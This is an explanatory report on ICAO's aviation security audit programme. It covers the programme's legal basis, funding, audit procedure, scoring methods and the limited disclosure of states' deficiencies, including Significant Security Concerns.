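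The Council could tighten these rules by making detailed guidance compulsory, as it did for dangerous goods. Annex 17 currently mentions ICAO's restricted security manual only in the foreword and in notes, which are not part of the Standards. Huang raises the possibility of making such guidance compulsory for security too, where rules need constant updating to deal with new threats. This would leave governments less room for weak measures, but it would also oblige them to follow detailed instructions that many of their own legislators could not read. Some governments would presumably notify differences, as the United States did in 1981.

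### Publishing differences without helping attackers

A notified difference on security may help an attacker, unlike one on safety, which is useful to almost everyone who reads it. Article 38 requires ICAO to inform governments and does not mention the public. But ICAO notes that Annex 15, on aeronautical information, requires states to publish significant differences between their regulations and ICAO's, and the foreword to Annex 17 draws states' attention to that requirement. Yet Standard 2.1.4 also requires states to protect sensitive security information.

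States can reconcile these duties for some differences. Suppose a government notifies ICAO that several small airports share one security committee, although Standard 3.2.3 calls for a committee at each. An attacker would learn almost nothing from this. Article 38 also covers rules stricter than ICAO's, since it applies to rules "differing in any particular respect". Notifying ICAO of a stricter rule would also tell an attacker almost nothing, and publishing the rule might even deter an attack.

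Publication would be dangerous if a state admitted, for example, that certain airports did not screen hold baggage for explosives. Leaving out the airports' names would help only a little, because an attacker could try to identify them by watching or bribing staff. For such gaps, a reasonable compromise would be to publish only the number of the Standard, or nothing, and to give governments the details in confidence. Standard 2.4.5 already requires states to protect security information that other states share with them.

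Even a confidential notice goes to 192 other governments, some of which may be hostile or careless with secrets. A state with a serious gap in its defences therefore has a security reason to keep quiet about it, as well as a wish to avoid embarrassment, but Article 38 makes no exception for either.

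## In what sense the audits are mandatory

Some states do not notify their differences, so ICAO needs other ways to find out how well they apply Annex 17. Before 2001, it got some of this information from "technical evaluations" of states that volunteered. The evaluators checked compliance with the annex and advised on improvements, and according to ICAO they found a "significant shortfall in compliance worldwide". But governments with something to hide had reason not to volunteer, and those that wanted help had reason to, so the findings could not be used to judge whether the remaining states were better or worse.

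### From safety audits to security audits

ICAO already had a model for auditing states that did not volunteer. The Assembly had directed it in Resolution A32-11 to carry out "regular, mandatory, systematic and harmonized safety audits" of all its members, and the safety audit programme, USOAP, began in 1999. ICAO's *Transition to a Comprehensive Systems Approach for Audits* (2004) explains why governments wanted these audits. A pilot licensed in one country may fly anywhere in the world, so every state depends on the others to issue licences carefully. The same reasoning applies to security, since a bomb loaded in one country may explode over another.

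Flight International reported that member states occasionally refused, on grounds of sovereignty, to recognise ICAO's mandate to conduct safety audits of them. ICAO hoped to persuade them by obtaining certification under ISO 9001, the international quality management standard. Certification could provide assurance about ICAO's methods but could not give it legal authority.

According to ICAO (2004), a progress report on USAP, the Assembly that met after the attacks of 11 September directed the Council and the Secretary General only to "consider the establishment" of a security audit programme. ICAO nevertheless often traces USAP to that Assembly's Resolution A33-1. The Assembly also told the Council to call a ministerial conference on security as early as possible. Flight International likewise reported in October 2001 that delegates had agreed to consider an audit system modelled on the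 one for safety.

Ministers and officials added the word "mandatory" four months later, when they met in Montréal on 19 and 20 February 2002. According to ICAO's *The Creation of the USAP*, they called for regular, mandatory, systematic and harmonized audits in all member states, the same four adjectives the Assembly had used for safety audits. UN News' *UN civil aviation organization to develop new global airport security regime* reported 714 participants from 154 states. Raymond Benjamin, then ECAC's executive secretary, had told Learmount beforehand that Europe would present a single position that fully agreed with the United States' position, which probably made the outcome easier to reach.

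The conference's declaration gave ICAO until 14 June 2002 to produce a plan, as Agence Europe (2002) reported. The Council adopted the Aviation Security Plan of Action that month, which included the audits as its third project. ICAO set up an audit unit in July and carried out its first security audit in November, 14 months after the attacks.

Swissinfo's *Aviation ministers take steps to improve airline security* describes a later meeting in Montréal where a number of states were reluctant to submit to outside review, although they had agreed to it in February. Urs Haldimann, the Swiss official who chaired the meeting, said that "in principle" they could no longer withdraw. He attributed their reluctance more to cost than to sovereignty, because some states now faced huge investments. The audit itself costs little compared with the scanners, fences and trained staff that a government may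 have to pay for afterwards.

### What the word "mandatory" covers

ICAO's Assembly has ordered ICAO to carry out the audits and asked governments to cooperate. In Resolution A35-9, it directed the Secretary General to continue a programme of "regular, mandatory, systematic" audits, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Memorandum of Cooperation* (2009). ICAO's staff must therefore plan to audit every member, whether or not it asks. ICAO's *Report of the Executive Committee on Agenda Item 13* (2025) contains a resolution, recommended for adoption by the full Assembly, that "urges" governments to sign a memorandum of understanding on the audits, submit their documents on time and help the auditors with their work. A 2004 draft resolution on safety audits used even weaker language, urging states to accept audits on the dates ICAO had chosen "as much as practicable".

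The Chicago Convention does not mention audits, and it gives ICAO no power to send inspectors into a country without the government's consent. ICAO obtains that consent through the memorandum, its agreement with each state on how the audits will work.

The Council endorsed a model text for the memorandum in the programme's first year. The current version commits the state to participate, requires it to provide information and help the auditors during their visit, and sets out a procedure for resolving disputes, according to ICAO's *The Universal Security Audit Programme* (2026), slides for a seminar in Nairobi. ICAO asks for a signed copy when it notifies a state of an audit, unless the state has already signed one.

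The programme's official principles make audits compulsory but also rely on states' consent. Under the universality principle in ICAO's *USAP Principles*, all member states "will be subject to" auditing and monitoring, based on the memorandum each has signed. Under the sovereignty principle, ICAO respects each state's authority over its own security, including its power to decide what to do about the deficiencies auditors find. Dobie, a trade journalist, described the arrangement more bluntly in 2002, writing that ICAO's experts would carry out the audits after "gaining permission" from the state.

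The audits are mandatory in the sense that ICAO schedules a state without waiting for an application, and all the members have agreed in principle that every one of them should accept. An audit still needs the state's permission, so it would be reasonable to call it voluntary. But ICAO's default scheduling and the members' agreement distinguish its audits from ECAC's *Aviation Security Audit Programme*, in which participation is "entirely voluntary". That programme also starts with a memorandum between the organisation and the state, so the memorandum alone cannot settle whether an audit is mandatory.

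Other governments would also notice if a state refused to be audited, because from the start ICAO regularly sent all its members a list of the states and airports it had audited. Those governments decide whether to accept flights by that state's airlines, which puts real pressure on it to allow an audit, although the pressure is not legal.

The audits are mandatory in the sense that ICAO must try to audit every state and each state is expected to agree. A state that signs the memorandum promises to take part, and would break that promise by turning the auditors away. But ICAO cannot audit a state that refuses to sign, and no state has to follow the auditors' advice.

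### Why an audit is not a surprise inspection

ICAO announces its audits in advance, so its auditors do not see an airport on an ordinary day. Under ICAO's *The Audit Process*, a state receives official notice of the dates four to six months ahead, along with documents to help it "appropriately prepare", and participates fully throughout the audit. It may know the dates even earlier, since ICAO now issues its schedule each June for the following year.

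A government can use that time to repair broken scanners, finish an overdue manual and put its best screeners on duty for the week of the visit. Inventing several years of inspection records or training a corps of inspectors from nothing would be much harder. Advance notice therefore weakens an audit more as a test of checkpoints than as a test of the institutions behind them, which are ICAO's main interest. Annex 17 leaves unannounced checks to the state's own inspectors, who may run covert tests.

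The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, lets a member state that suspects another of cheating request a "challenge inspection" of any site on the other's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. Treaties need such powers when a government may gain from breaking the rules in secret.

ICAO's audits are based on the assumption that the government wants secure airports but may lack the laws, money or trained people to achieve them. This is usually reasonable, because few governments want flights from their own capitals to be bombed. The assumption is less reliable when officials would rather conceal a failure than pay to correct it. The auditors then depend on the cooperation of people who have a reason to mislead them.

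### How close the audits have come to being universal

ICAO had carried out 45 security audits by the end of July 2004. Auditors had visited three airports in China and Ben-Gurion in Israel, so the audits were not confined to small or weak states. ICAO expected to audit all 188 of its members at the time by the end of 2007, and it came close. The table combines figures from ICAO's *The First Cycle of USAP Audits and Follow up Visits*, an ICAO page on the second cycle, and the Nairobi slides.

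| Period | Member states covered | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| First cycle, 2002–2007 | 181 | Nine states left out because of UN security restrictions |
| Second cycle, 2008–2013 | 177 | Some states left out for UN security reasons; others referred for assistance first |
| Continuous monitoring, 2015–2025 | 181 | Twelve of the present 193 members had no audit activity |

By the end of 2024, ICAO had audited 188 of its 193 member states at least once, according to ICAO (2025), a report by the Council to the Assembly. Few international inspection schemes can match this coverage. However, the total includes states last audited many years ago, and some audits under continuous monitoring involved no visit. Of the 291 activities between 2015 and 2025, 205 were on-site audits, 63 were audits of documents, and 23 were missions to check whether states had resolved the most serious problems.

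The word "regular" also needs qualifying. ICAO now aims to audit the states it considers riskiest every three years and the least risky every ten. It completed 84 audits from 2022 to 2024, an average of 28 a year. At that rate, auditing all 193 member states once would take almost seven years.

The states missing from the record are not a random selection, because ICAO follows the UN's security ratings for countries and keeps its staff out of some places with wars or a high risk of terrorism. Armed conflict, civil unrest and terrorism also raise a state's score in the formula that ICAO uses to decide whom to audit first, so ICAO may be unable to audit some of the states where an audit is most urgent.

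Other states miss an audit because their systems are too weak. ICAO's *USAP CMA Activities* says that some are "not in a position to derive full benefit" from one, and that ICAO refers them to its assistance programmes instead and names them on its secure website. This is sensible, because a long list of deficiencies does little for a government that already knows it has almost no inspectors. But other governments then have no recent audit of some of the countries they have most reason to worry about.

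ICAO made 172 follow-up visits after the first audit cycle. Several states did not receive one because they had submitted no corrective action plan or had made too little progress on the one they had submitted. A government could therefore avoid a follow-up visit by not acting on the audit's findings.

### Postponed audits

A state can delay an audit without refusing it by asking ICAO to postpone it. From 2022 to 2024, states asked ICAO to postpone about 30 per cent of its security audits. In those years, ICAO postponed 34 security activities at states' request and carried out 114, including training courses and seminars as well as audits. Over the same period, it postponed ten safety activities and carried out 97.

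Many of these postponement requests came very late, although states had known the schedule since the previous June. ICAO then had too little time to prepare an audit of another country and often had to cancel the slot. Late postponements therefore affect other states too. They can waste travel money and auditors' training, and they disrupt the order of priority that ICAO has set based on risk.

The figures do not show how many of the requests were reasonable. An election, an earthquake or the closure of a terminal would justify a postponement, and a delay of a few months does little harm if the audit then goes ahead. But a government that expects a bad result has a strong incentive to ask for more time, and one that asks repeatedly comes close to refusing the audit without openly doing so.

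ICAO has tougher rules on postponing safety audits than security audits. States should request a postponement of a safety audit at least 120 days ahead, and ICAO invites those that ask later to pay the costs it cannot recover, unless the circumstances are exceptional. It tells the other member states the reasons for each postponement. If a state keeps postponing, ICAO can formally demand information and may eventually declare a significant safety concern, which is a serious public embarrassment. For security audits, ICAO has changed its scheduling to give states more notice, and in 2025 the Council invited the Assembly to urge states not to ask for postponements without "a compelling reason". Applying the safety rules to security audits would make them closer to mandatory in practice, though states would keep their right to refuse.

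### Who pays for the audits and who carries them out

ICAO's members made the audits mandatory in 2002 but left most of the funding voluntary. According to Dobie, the Plan of Action would cost at least $17.1 million, with about $15.7 million of that to come from voluntary pledges. The United States had set aside $1.5 million for the first year.

By 2004 ICAO had not raised enough money for the whole first cycle of audits. Officials had proposed moving some of the costs into the regular budget for 2005 to 2007, but ICAO left them out because it was short of money. The Council asked the Assembly to give the programme priority in the 2008 to 2010 budget and promised to bring the audits into the regular budget gradually.

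The regular budget now covers part of the cost, but ICAO still needs donations. In 2025 the Council reported that the safety and security audit programmes had become more dependent on voluntary money and staff. The resolution put to the Assembly that October noted that the recovery in the number of security audits after the COVID-19 pandemic had been "largely funded by voluntary contributions". Without donations, ICAO would presumably have audited fewer states.

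Governments also lend ICAO the auditors, because it cannot afford to employ all the specialists it needs. ICAO trains and certifies officials from national administrations and borrows them for individual audits. In July 2004 its roster had 128 certified auditors from 63 states, and it now has 143 auditors. Some governments lend an expert for years at a time to lead audit teams, but the Council's report mentions only one such loan to the security programme for 2022 to 2024, from the United Kingdom.

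This arrangement puts the audits' independence at risk. A donor could expect gentle treatment, or stop giving after a harsh report. Officials who criticise another country's airports may remember that its officials could one day audit theirs. Donors may also have their own aims. *International Civil Aviation Organization*, an archived Canadian page, describes the funding, personnel and technical help Canada gave the programme, and presents participation as serving Canada's own aviation security policy. That aim is respectable, but a government with worse aims could also offer money and staff.

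ICAO partly guards against these risks by requiring auditors to pass its examinations, having them work from the same standard questions everywhere, and deciding which states to audit. Drawing auditors from many countries makes it harder for any one government to dominate the programme. Borrowed auditors also take what they have learned back to their own administrations, a benefit that a permanent corps would not provide.

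Outsiders cannot test how well these safeguards work, because they would need to compare the reports on donors with those on other states, and the reports are confidential. There is no public evidence that donors get better results, but the confidentiality rules would probably keep any such evidence from the public.

Moving the whole cost to the regular budget would reduce the risk, although the audited states would still be paying. Under the Chicago Convention, the Assembly decides each state's share of ICAO's expenses and may suspend the vote of a state that fails to pay. A government that disliked its audit could therefore lose its vote if it withheld its contribution, a penalty it doesn't face for withholding a donation. But the Assembly is made up of the audited governments, and they have not made this change in more than twenty years.

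The conflict of interest is clearest in ICAO's cost-recovery audits, which a state requests and pays for. ICAO must agree the type, scope and dates of these audits with the state, whereas it decides the type and scope of an ordinary audit alone. It treats the results of both kinds of audit the same way, and can still declare a significant security concern against a state that requested its own audit.

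## How an audit is done and what its scores measure

A state that pays for a cost-recovery audit goes through the same procedure as any other. ICAO gives at least 120 days' notice, and the auditors visit for a week or more. Over roughly the next six months, ICAO sends its report, the state draws up a corrective action plan, and ICAO reviews the plan. The process therefore takes about ten months, and the corrections can take much longer.

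### Before the visit

ICAO sets out the dates, type and scope of the audit in its notification letter and names the airports that the auditors will visit. ICAO's *USAP-CMA Activity Process Audit Preparation* (2026), slides from the Nairobi seminar, lists the grounds for choosing an airport, including its passenger traffic, earlier audits there, signs of a serious security problem, and how close it is to the offices of the appropriate authority. The main airport of a capital city is therefore a likely choice. In the first cycle, ICAO planned to audit a single airport in over 90 per cent of states and no more than three in any. In a large country, the main airport may be a poor guide to security at the smaller ones.

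Each state has a national coordinator who deals with ICAO. ICAO asks the state to return a questionnaire about its laws, authorities and security measures 60 days before the audit, according to ICAO's *USAP-CMA Tools* (2026). With the questionnaire, the state sends its legislation, its national programmes, the airport's security programme, and the schedule of its own inspections for the current and previous years.

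The state must also complete a compliance checklist covering every provision of Annex 17. For each provision, officials cite the national rule that implements it or describe how their rule differs, including whether it is stricter or less protective. Many governments did not make this comparison when only Article 38 required it, but an audit gives them a deadline. The auditors then compare the checklist with the differences the state has notified.

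ICAO discloses the questions that its auditors use. The current list, issued in July 2025, has 494 protocol questions in nine areas, from 30 questions on border controls to 75 on airport operations (ICAO, 2025). For most questions, ICAO gives examples of the evidence that auditors should look for. Each question relates to one Standard and to one of eight critical elements, the parts of a state's oversight system that an audit examines. The questions cover 93 of the 95 Standards in Annex 17 and 23 Standards in Annex 9, which deals with border formalities. A government can prepare its answers in advance, and ICAO expects states to use the questions to assess themselves between audits.

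### The auditors

A member of ICAO's own audit staff leads each team. The other members come from the roster of officials whom governments lend, and ICAO chooses them for their expertise, location and command of the audit language, which is English, French or Spanish. It excludes anyone who has assisted the state in the past 24 months or carried out oversight there for another authority, which makes it less likely that auditors will judge their own work. The state receives the names at least two months ahead and may comment on them.

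Candidates for the auditor roster must pass a training course and then complete on-the-job training before ICAO certifies them. ICAO held one course a year from 2022 to 2024, in Abu Dhabi, Kenya and Fiji, and 33 people passed. It also runs four online sessions a year to keep certified auditors up to date. The roster had 143 auditors at the end of 2024, and ICAO's *Auditor Training and Certification* now puts the number at more than 150.

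Most of these auditors probably get little practice. ICAO carried out 71 on-site audits from 2022 to 2024. If three borrowed auditors had joined each one, the 143 people on the roster would have averaged about one and a half audits each in three years. Consistent marking must therefore depend heavily on the team leaders and the written guidance under each question.

### The visit

In 2004 a typical audit took four auditors eight days. ICAO no longer gives a standard figure, and sets team size and visit length according to the scope of the audit and the number of airports. A visit to Oman lasted ten days, from 9 to 18 February 2025, according to the announcement by the country's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), *Oman Records Strong Performance in Aviation Security Compliance* (2025).

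The audit opens with a briefing for officials and, usually, the aviation industry. The auditors then spend several days reviewing documents and holding interviews before going to the airport. ICAO's *USAP-CMA Activity Process Audit Conduct* (2026) includes a sample timetable in which the team works in two groups. On the fourth day, one group observes airport operations while the other observes passenger and baggage screening. In the afternoon they move on to cargo companies and aircraft security, and they may return at night.

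As part of the document review, auditors check a state's quality control by examining the records of its inspections over the previous 24 months and reading a representative sample of the reports, including all those on the airport they will visit. They look for evidence that inspectors monitored every security measure at least once and made some unannounced visits.

At the airport, auditors watch staff at work and visit airlines, caterers and freight companies. An official from the appropriate authority should be present at every visit. ICAO does not treat these visits as audits of the companies. Auditors may not do anything that could look like a covert test of security.

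The auditors mark each question "satisfactory", "not satisfactory", "not applicable" or "undetermined". They should accept an unusual method if it achieves the same result, but a lack of evidence normally counts against the state. ICAO also allows them to record a deficiency where the state has used its right under Article 38 to notify a difference, so the state may still lose marks. The audit measures how closely a state follows the Standards, not whether it has broken the Convention.

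The team leader briefs the national coordinator every day, so the results should not come as a surprise. On the last day, the leader gives officials an overview of the main problems and hands over the draft findings and recommendations.

### From findings to corrections

ICAO trains officials with examples from an imaginary country called Usapia. In one, auditors find that cargo screeners confuse high-risk cargo with dangerous goods. Usapia's national programme defines high-risk cargo, but the government has issued no guidance on handling it and the airport has no procedures for it. Retraining the screeners alone would not fill these gaps. The auditors record one finding with three recommendations: write the guidance, make the airport adopt procedures, and ensure that staff follow them.

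The confidential report is due within 60 days of the final debriefing, and the state must submit its corrective action plan within 60 days of receiving the report. Both deadlines are the same as in 2004. According to ICAO's *USAP-CMA Activity Process Audit Report* (2026), ICAO then takes about 60 days to check that the plan is complete and coherent, and asks the state to resubmit any plan that does not fully address the recommendations.

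ICAO ranks its recommendations from "low", for gaps in policies and regulations, to "very high", for serious failures in critical security controls. States should deal with the most urgent ones within 30 days of the debriefing, which may be before they receive the final report. ICAO also has a faster procedure for Significant Security Concerns, which are failures that create an immediate risk.

The state must give each action in its plan a start date, a completion date and a responsible office. For duties that never end, such as inspecting airports, ICAO uses 31 December 2099 as the completion date. The state also reports its progress as a percentage, which can overstate it. In one of the Usapia examples, the government must update its rules to match the latest amendment to Annex 17. It has consulted the industry, obtained its national committee's endorsement and half finished the redrafting,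 but has not approved the new rules. ICAO's form shows this as 63 per cent complete, the average of 100, 100, 50 and 0, although the old rules are still in force.

After the first cycle, ICAO normally made a return visit in the second year to check whether the state had carried out its plan. Under continuous monitoring, ICAO uses validation missions for Significant Security Concerns. Its regional offices track the state's progress on other deficiencies, and auditors read the latest progress report before the next audit. This is cheaper, but ICAO may have to rely on the state's own account of its corrections for several years.

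### The eight critical elements

The table gives examples of evidence for each element, drawn mainly from the guidance that ICAO prints under the protocol questions.

| Critical element | Evidence that auditors look for |
|---|---|
| 1. Primary legislation | A law that creates the appropriate authority and lets it order immediate security measures; inspectors' right of access to premises and records |
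| 2. Programmes and regulations | An approved and current national programme, with a policy on each relevant Standard |
| 3. Appropriate authority and its responsibilities | Documents naming who is responsible for each task, such as screening hold baggage; enough money and qualified staff |
| 4. Qualifications and training | Minimum qualifications for inspectors; initial, on-the-job and recurrent training |
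| 5. Guidance, tools and security-critical information | A list of prohibited items; approved screening methods; standard objects for covert tests |
| 6. Certification and approval | A system for certifying screeners; airport procedures that cover events such as a breakdown of the scanners |
| 7. Quality control | Schedules and reports of the state's audits, inspections and tests |
| 8. Resolution of security concerns | Records of corrections and penalties; security measures that work when auditors observe them |

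Elements 1 to 5 are mostly things a state must set up, and elements 6 to 8 are things it must keep doing. An exercise for officials in ICAO's *A State's Aviation Security Oversight* (2026) shows how they fit together by breaking down Standard 4.4.1, on screening passengers, into a national requirement, a responsible body, trained staff, acceptable methods, written procedures, monitoring, and the correction of deficiencies. A state could therefore have a well-run checkpoint on the day of the visit and still fail several questions about it.

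Element 8 covers more than its name suggests. It includes most of the questions about what auditors observe at the airport, such as whether staff screen passengers "consistently and effectively". ICAO presumably puts these questions there because a capable state would already have found and corrected any failure that a visiting auditor can see.

### From compliance to oversight

ICAO's first cycle of audits, from 2002 to 2007, mainly measured how far each state complied with Annex 17, although auditors also assessed whether the state's laws and institutions could sustain that compliance. Follow-up visits showed that states had corrected many deficiencies but often still needed a comprehensive oversight system. Without one, problems corrected at a checkpoint could recur long before ICAO's next visit.

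For the second cycle, from January 2008 to June 2013, ICAO therefore made it the first objective of its audits to assess the state's capability for oversight, using the critical elements. Auditors still measured compliance with Annex 17 and began to examine the security provisions of Annex 9.

ICAO concluded from the second cycle that one kind of audit did not suit every state. Under the continuous monitoring approach, in full use since 2015, ICAO has three main kinds of audit:

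- **Documentation-based audits** are for states with the most developed systems. An auditor reviews their documents from a distance, though these states still receive a visit from time to time.
- **Oversight-focused audits** are for states whose quality control exists but needs strengthening. Auditors visit, and concentrate on how the state checks its own airports.
- **Compliance-focused audits** are for states with little or no quality control. Auditors spend more of the visit watching security measures directly.

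This division of effort is sensible because ICAO can check a state's own inspectors where they are reliable, but has to examine the airport directly where there are hardly any.

ICAO gives each state a risk score to decide how often to audit it. In ICAO's worked examples, which again use imaginary countries, the score is the product of three numbers: the threat in the country, the vulnerability of its security system, and the opportunity for attack, which depends on its air traffic. The three-year interval applies to scores of 300 or more, and the ten-year interval to scores below 50.

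| Imaginary country | Threat | Vulnerability | Opportunity | Score | Audit interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoradéa | 4 | 11 | 7 | 308 | 3 years |
| Noland | 2 | 3 | 10 | 60 | 9 years |
| Barova | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 years |

Because ICAO multiplies the numbers, a quiet country with few flights can have poor security and still wait a decade for an audit. Barova is far more vulnerable than Noland but goes longer between audits. This is reasonable if the aim is to protect as many passengers as possible, but an attacker may prefer to start from a small, badly protected airport and connect to a larger one. Besides the formula, ICAO considers regional balance, travel between countries and requests from states.

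### How ICAO calculates effective implementation

ICAO's basic measure is effective implementation, which it calculates for each critical element. Nigerian Flight Deck's *Nigeria’s Performance in Latest ICAO USAP-CMA Audit Declines to 71.04%* (2024) gives the formula:

Effective implementation = satisfactory protocol questions ÷ applicable protocol questions

The calculation excludes questions that do not apply, so questions about transit flights do not affect the score of a country that has none.

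ICAO then has to combine the elements into one figure, and the result depends on the method. A state with satisfactory answers to 9 of 10 questions on legislation and 20 of 50 on quality control would score 90 per cent and 40 per cent on the two elements, for an average of 65 per cent. If ICAO pooled the questions instead, the state would have 29 satisfactory answers out of 60, or 48 per cent.

ICAO averages the elements' scores, so in the example each question on legislation is worth five points of the final score and each question on quality control is worth one. A government can therefore raise its average quickly by passing a law, even if its inspectors still neglect most of their work.

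Pooling the questions would have the opposite fault, because a short element would barely affect the score. A state that failed all 10 questions on legislation but passed 45 of the 50 on quality control would score 75 per cent if the questions were pooled and 45 per cent if the two elements were averaged, and its inspectors might have no legal power to enforce anything. ICAO's choice to average is defensible because each element depends on the others, but the average is useful only alongside the eight separate scores. In ICAO's specimen report for officials, the overall score of 77.8 per cent includes 100 per cent for legislation and 58 per cent for quality control.

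All questions within an element count equally. For example, a question about whether the law creates an appropriate authority has the same weight as one about whether the government has made its main security objective available to the industry. The formula does not include the priority that ICAO gives to a recommendation.

Some questions also overlap. Auditors must give question 6.137, on guidance about detecting explosives in hold baggage, the same mark as question 6.115, on guidance about screening that baggage. Both belong to element 5, so one weakness lowers the score twice. For these reasons, a difference of two or three points between countries probably means very little.

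### The two indicators

The *sustainability indicator* is the average effective implementation of the eight critical elements. It measures whether a state has the institutions to keep its airports secure between audits. The *compliance indicator* is the average of a state's results on the relevant Standards, and ICAO calls it "indicative".

Only the protocol questions that ICAO marks with an asterisk count towards compliance. For example, the question of whether staff screen transfer passengers effectively has an asterisk, but the question of whether the state has named a body to screen them counts only towards sustainability. Several questions about laws and written procedures also have an asterisk, so compliance does not depend on practice alone.

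The two scores can differ. In its 2024 audit, Nigeria scored 71.04 per cent for sustainability and 59.82 per cent for compliance, according to Nigerian Flight Deck. Within the compliance results, it scored 100 per cent for air traffic services and 40 per cent for quality control. After the debriefing that March, the country's airports authority announced that the head of the audit team was pleased with its performance, so a government's account of a debriefing cannot replace the scores.

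Nigeria's sustainability score had been 96.3 per cent in 2015. The 25-point fall suggests a real decline, but some of it may come from stricter questions. ICAO revised the audit questions after Amendment 18, including those on cargo, training and the certification of screeners.

Comparing compliance scores over time is harder still because, between 2022 and 2024, ICAO changed how it calculates them. It wanted the indicator to reflect more accurately how far states comply and their efforts to do so. ICAO told the Assembly that the change made comparison with earlier years impossible. A difference between a state's old and new scores may be due entirely to the new calculation method. The sustainability indicator did not change in this way, and ICAO still compares it with the results of the second cycle.

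In a documentation-based audit, the auditor cannot watch anyone at work, and marks questions about security on the ground as "undetermined" unless an earlier visit has answered them. A state's recent score can therefore combine this year's documents with what auditors saw at a checkpoint several years ago.

### Why a score is not a detection rate

A compliance score is an average of judgments about rules, procedures and observed practice. It does not measure how likely a screener is to notice a weapon, so a score of 80 per cent does not mean that screeners would find 80 per cent of weapons.

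A covert test comes much closer to measuring that probability. An inspector hides a deactivated firearm or an inert bomb in a bag, sends it through the checkpoint, and records whether the staff find it. ICAO's auditors do not do this, and the screeners they watch know they are being observed. The auditors instead check whether the state runs enough of these tests to reveal trends (question 3.080) and what it does about the failures (question 3.085).

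Neither question sets a pass mark. If a state's inspectors sent 100 test weapons through its checkpoints and the screeners missed 40, the state could still receive a satisfactory mark on both questions if it retrained the screeners and tested them again. A state with excellent screeners and no tests would fail. That is the right result if ICAO wants to measure oversight, because only the first government knows that it has a problem. But other governments could not tell from the score that the screeners had missed 40 weapons.

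Auditors see some evidence of how screeners perform. Many X-ray machines can insert a false image of a weapon into the picture of a real bag, a technique called threat image projection. Where an airport uses it, auditors check the settings and the procedures for evaluating screeners' results. They can also examine routine test records. However, the scores reflect all this evidence only as a few satisfactory or unsatisfactory answers.

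ICAO could not easily measure detection rates itself during a short visit. If screeners found 18 of 20 test weapons, the observed rate would be 90 per cent, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. A national figure would require many more tests, at different airports and times of day. Uniting Aviation's *A new direction* accordingly describes the audits as an indication of compliance, and notes that they do not replace foreign inspection programmes, in which governments send their own inspectors to airports abroad.

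## Who is told about a state's deficiencies

Under its confidentiality rule, ICAO releases an audit report and all related documents only to the audited state. Even a government that inspects a foreign airport itself cannot get ICAO's report on that airport from ICAO. ICAO keeps paper records under strict physical controls and, between 2022 and 2024, adopted an encrypted filing system for sensitive audit information.

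ICAO gives other governments a summary of the security deficiencies it finds in a state, and gives the public only figures that do not identify any state. Many people believe that it publishes the deficiencies to shame governments into correcting them. The mistake is understandable, because ICAO does publish the results of its safety audits, and the United States issues public notices about some foreign airports. ICAO adds to the confusion by referring to the "publication" of security concerns on a portal that only governments can open.

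| Information | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Full audit report, with findings and recommendations | The audited state |
| Two charts summarising the results | All member states, on a secure website |
| The existence of an unresolved Significant Security Concern, without details | All member states, on the same website |
| Global averages and common deficiencies, without the names of states | The public |

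One chart shows how far a state has implemented each of the eight critical elements, and the other shows its compliance with Annex 17. Another government could learn from the charts that a country's quality control is poor, but not which airport has untrained screeners or a hole in its fence. ICAO calls this policy limited transparency. According to ICAO, it applies to every audit under continuous monitoring, and some information is also available from the second cycle. The memorandum of understanding that states sign before an audit provides for this disclosure. According to ICAO's review of 2020, 179 of the 193 member states had signed it by the end of that year.

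ICAO publishes audit results for the world as a whole. Its 2025 report to its Assembly gives a global average of 72.01 per cent for sustainability and 70.65 per cent for compliance with Annex 17. The weakest critical element was quality control, at 55.60 per cent. About 48 per cent of audited states had not ensured that everyone who screens passengers or bags is certified, and 39 per cent lacked enough qualified inspectors with the legal power to do their job. The report also lists the states that ICAO audited in each year. A passenger can therefore find out that ICAO audited a particular country in 2023, but not whether that country had ensured that all its screeners were certified.

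### How other governments came to see the results

During the first cycle of audits, ICAO told its members which states and airports it had audited, but not what it had found. In August 2007, with that cycle almost complete, the United States submitted a paper, *The Universal Security Audit Programme (USAP)* (ICAO, 2007), asking the Assembly to consider disclosing more.

The Americans accepted that the audits had done some good. Follow-up visits had shown that most states were carrying out their corrective action plans. But a small number had made little or no progress, and most of these were also struggling with ICAO's safety rules. ICAO's staff attributed this to shortages of money and qualified people, frequent changes of senior officials and, in some cases, complacency and a lack of interest.

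ICAO had recently set up a board of senior staff to recommend a strategy for each of these states, and it could refer the most stubborn cases to the Council. The United States supported this but regarded it as a long-term remedy. In the meantime, other countries' airlines were still flying to the airports concerned, and their governments did not know about the deficiencies. The paper therefore proposed that ICAO notify all member states when a state left deficiencies uncorrected for a sustained period. The notice, which would not describe the weaknesses, would allow a worried government to approach the state directly and agree on extra protection for its own flights.

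In response, the Assembly directed the Council to consider limited transparency. The resulting system goes further than the American proposal in that its charts cover every state audited under continuous monitoring, including those that correct their deficiencies promptly. But it may do less about a state that ignores less urgent recommendations for years, because ICAO describes no special notice for such a state. Other governments can see the state's low scores, but these come from its last audit and do not show whether it has done anything since.

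Governments seem content with this compromise. ICAO's *Draft Text for the Report on Agenda Item 13* (2025) contains a resolution endorsing "a limited level of disclosure", including prompt notice of Significant Security Concerns. As in 2007, the justification is that states need to know about unresolved concerns, but sensitive information should stay out of public view.

### Significant Security Concerns

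In February 2010 the Council approved a faster procedure for the most serious failures, called Significant Security Concerns. These arise when a state's appropriate authority lets aviation activities continue even though critical security controls do not meet the minimum requirements of the state and of Annex 17, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. The critical controls include the screening of passengers and baggage, their protection after screening, cargo and catering security, access to restricted areas, and the security of departing aircraft. Regularly loading unscreened suitcases onto international flights would probably qualify, while an out-of-date training manual would not.

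ICAO describes the procedure as follows:

1. During the audit, the auditors tell the state that they have found a preliminary concern.
2. An ICAO validation committee decides whether to confirm it.
3. If the committee confirms the concern, ICAO sends the state a written notice with the detailed finding and a recommendation. The state receives it within 15 calendar days of the debriefing that ends the audit.
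4. The state has an agreed period of up to 15 calendar days to resolve the deficiency or reduce the risk.
5. If the state does not do so in time, ICAO tells all member states through the secure website that an unresolved concern exists, but gives no details.

Other governments may therefore learn of an immediate risk about a month after the auditors leave, and until then their airlines may keep flying from the airport without extra precautions. The delay gives the state time to close the gaps that can be fixed within days, since announcing them while they are still open would only increase the danger. It also rewards quick action, because a state that meets the deadline can keep the matter from other governments.

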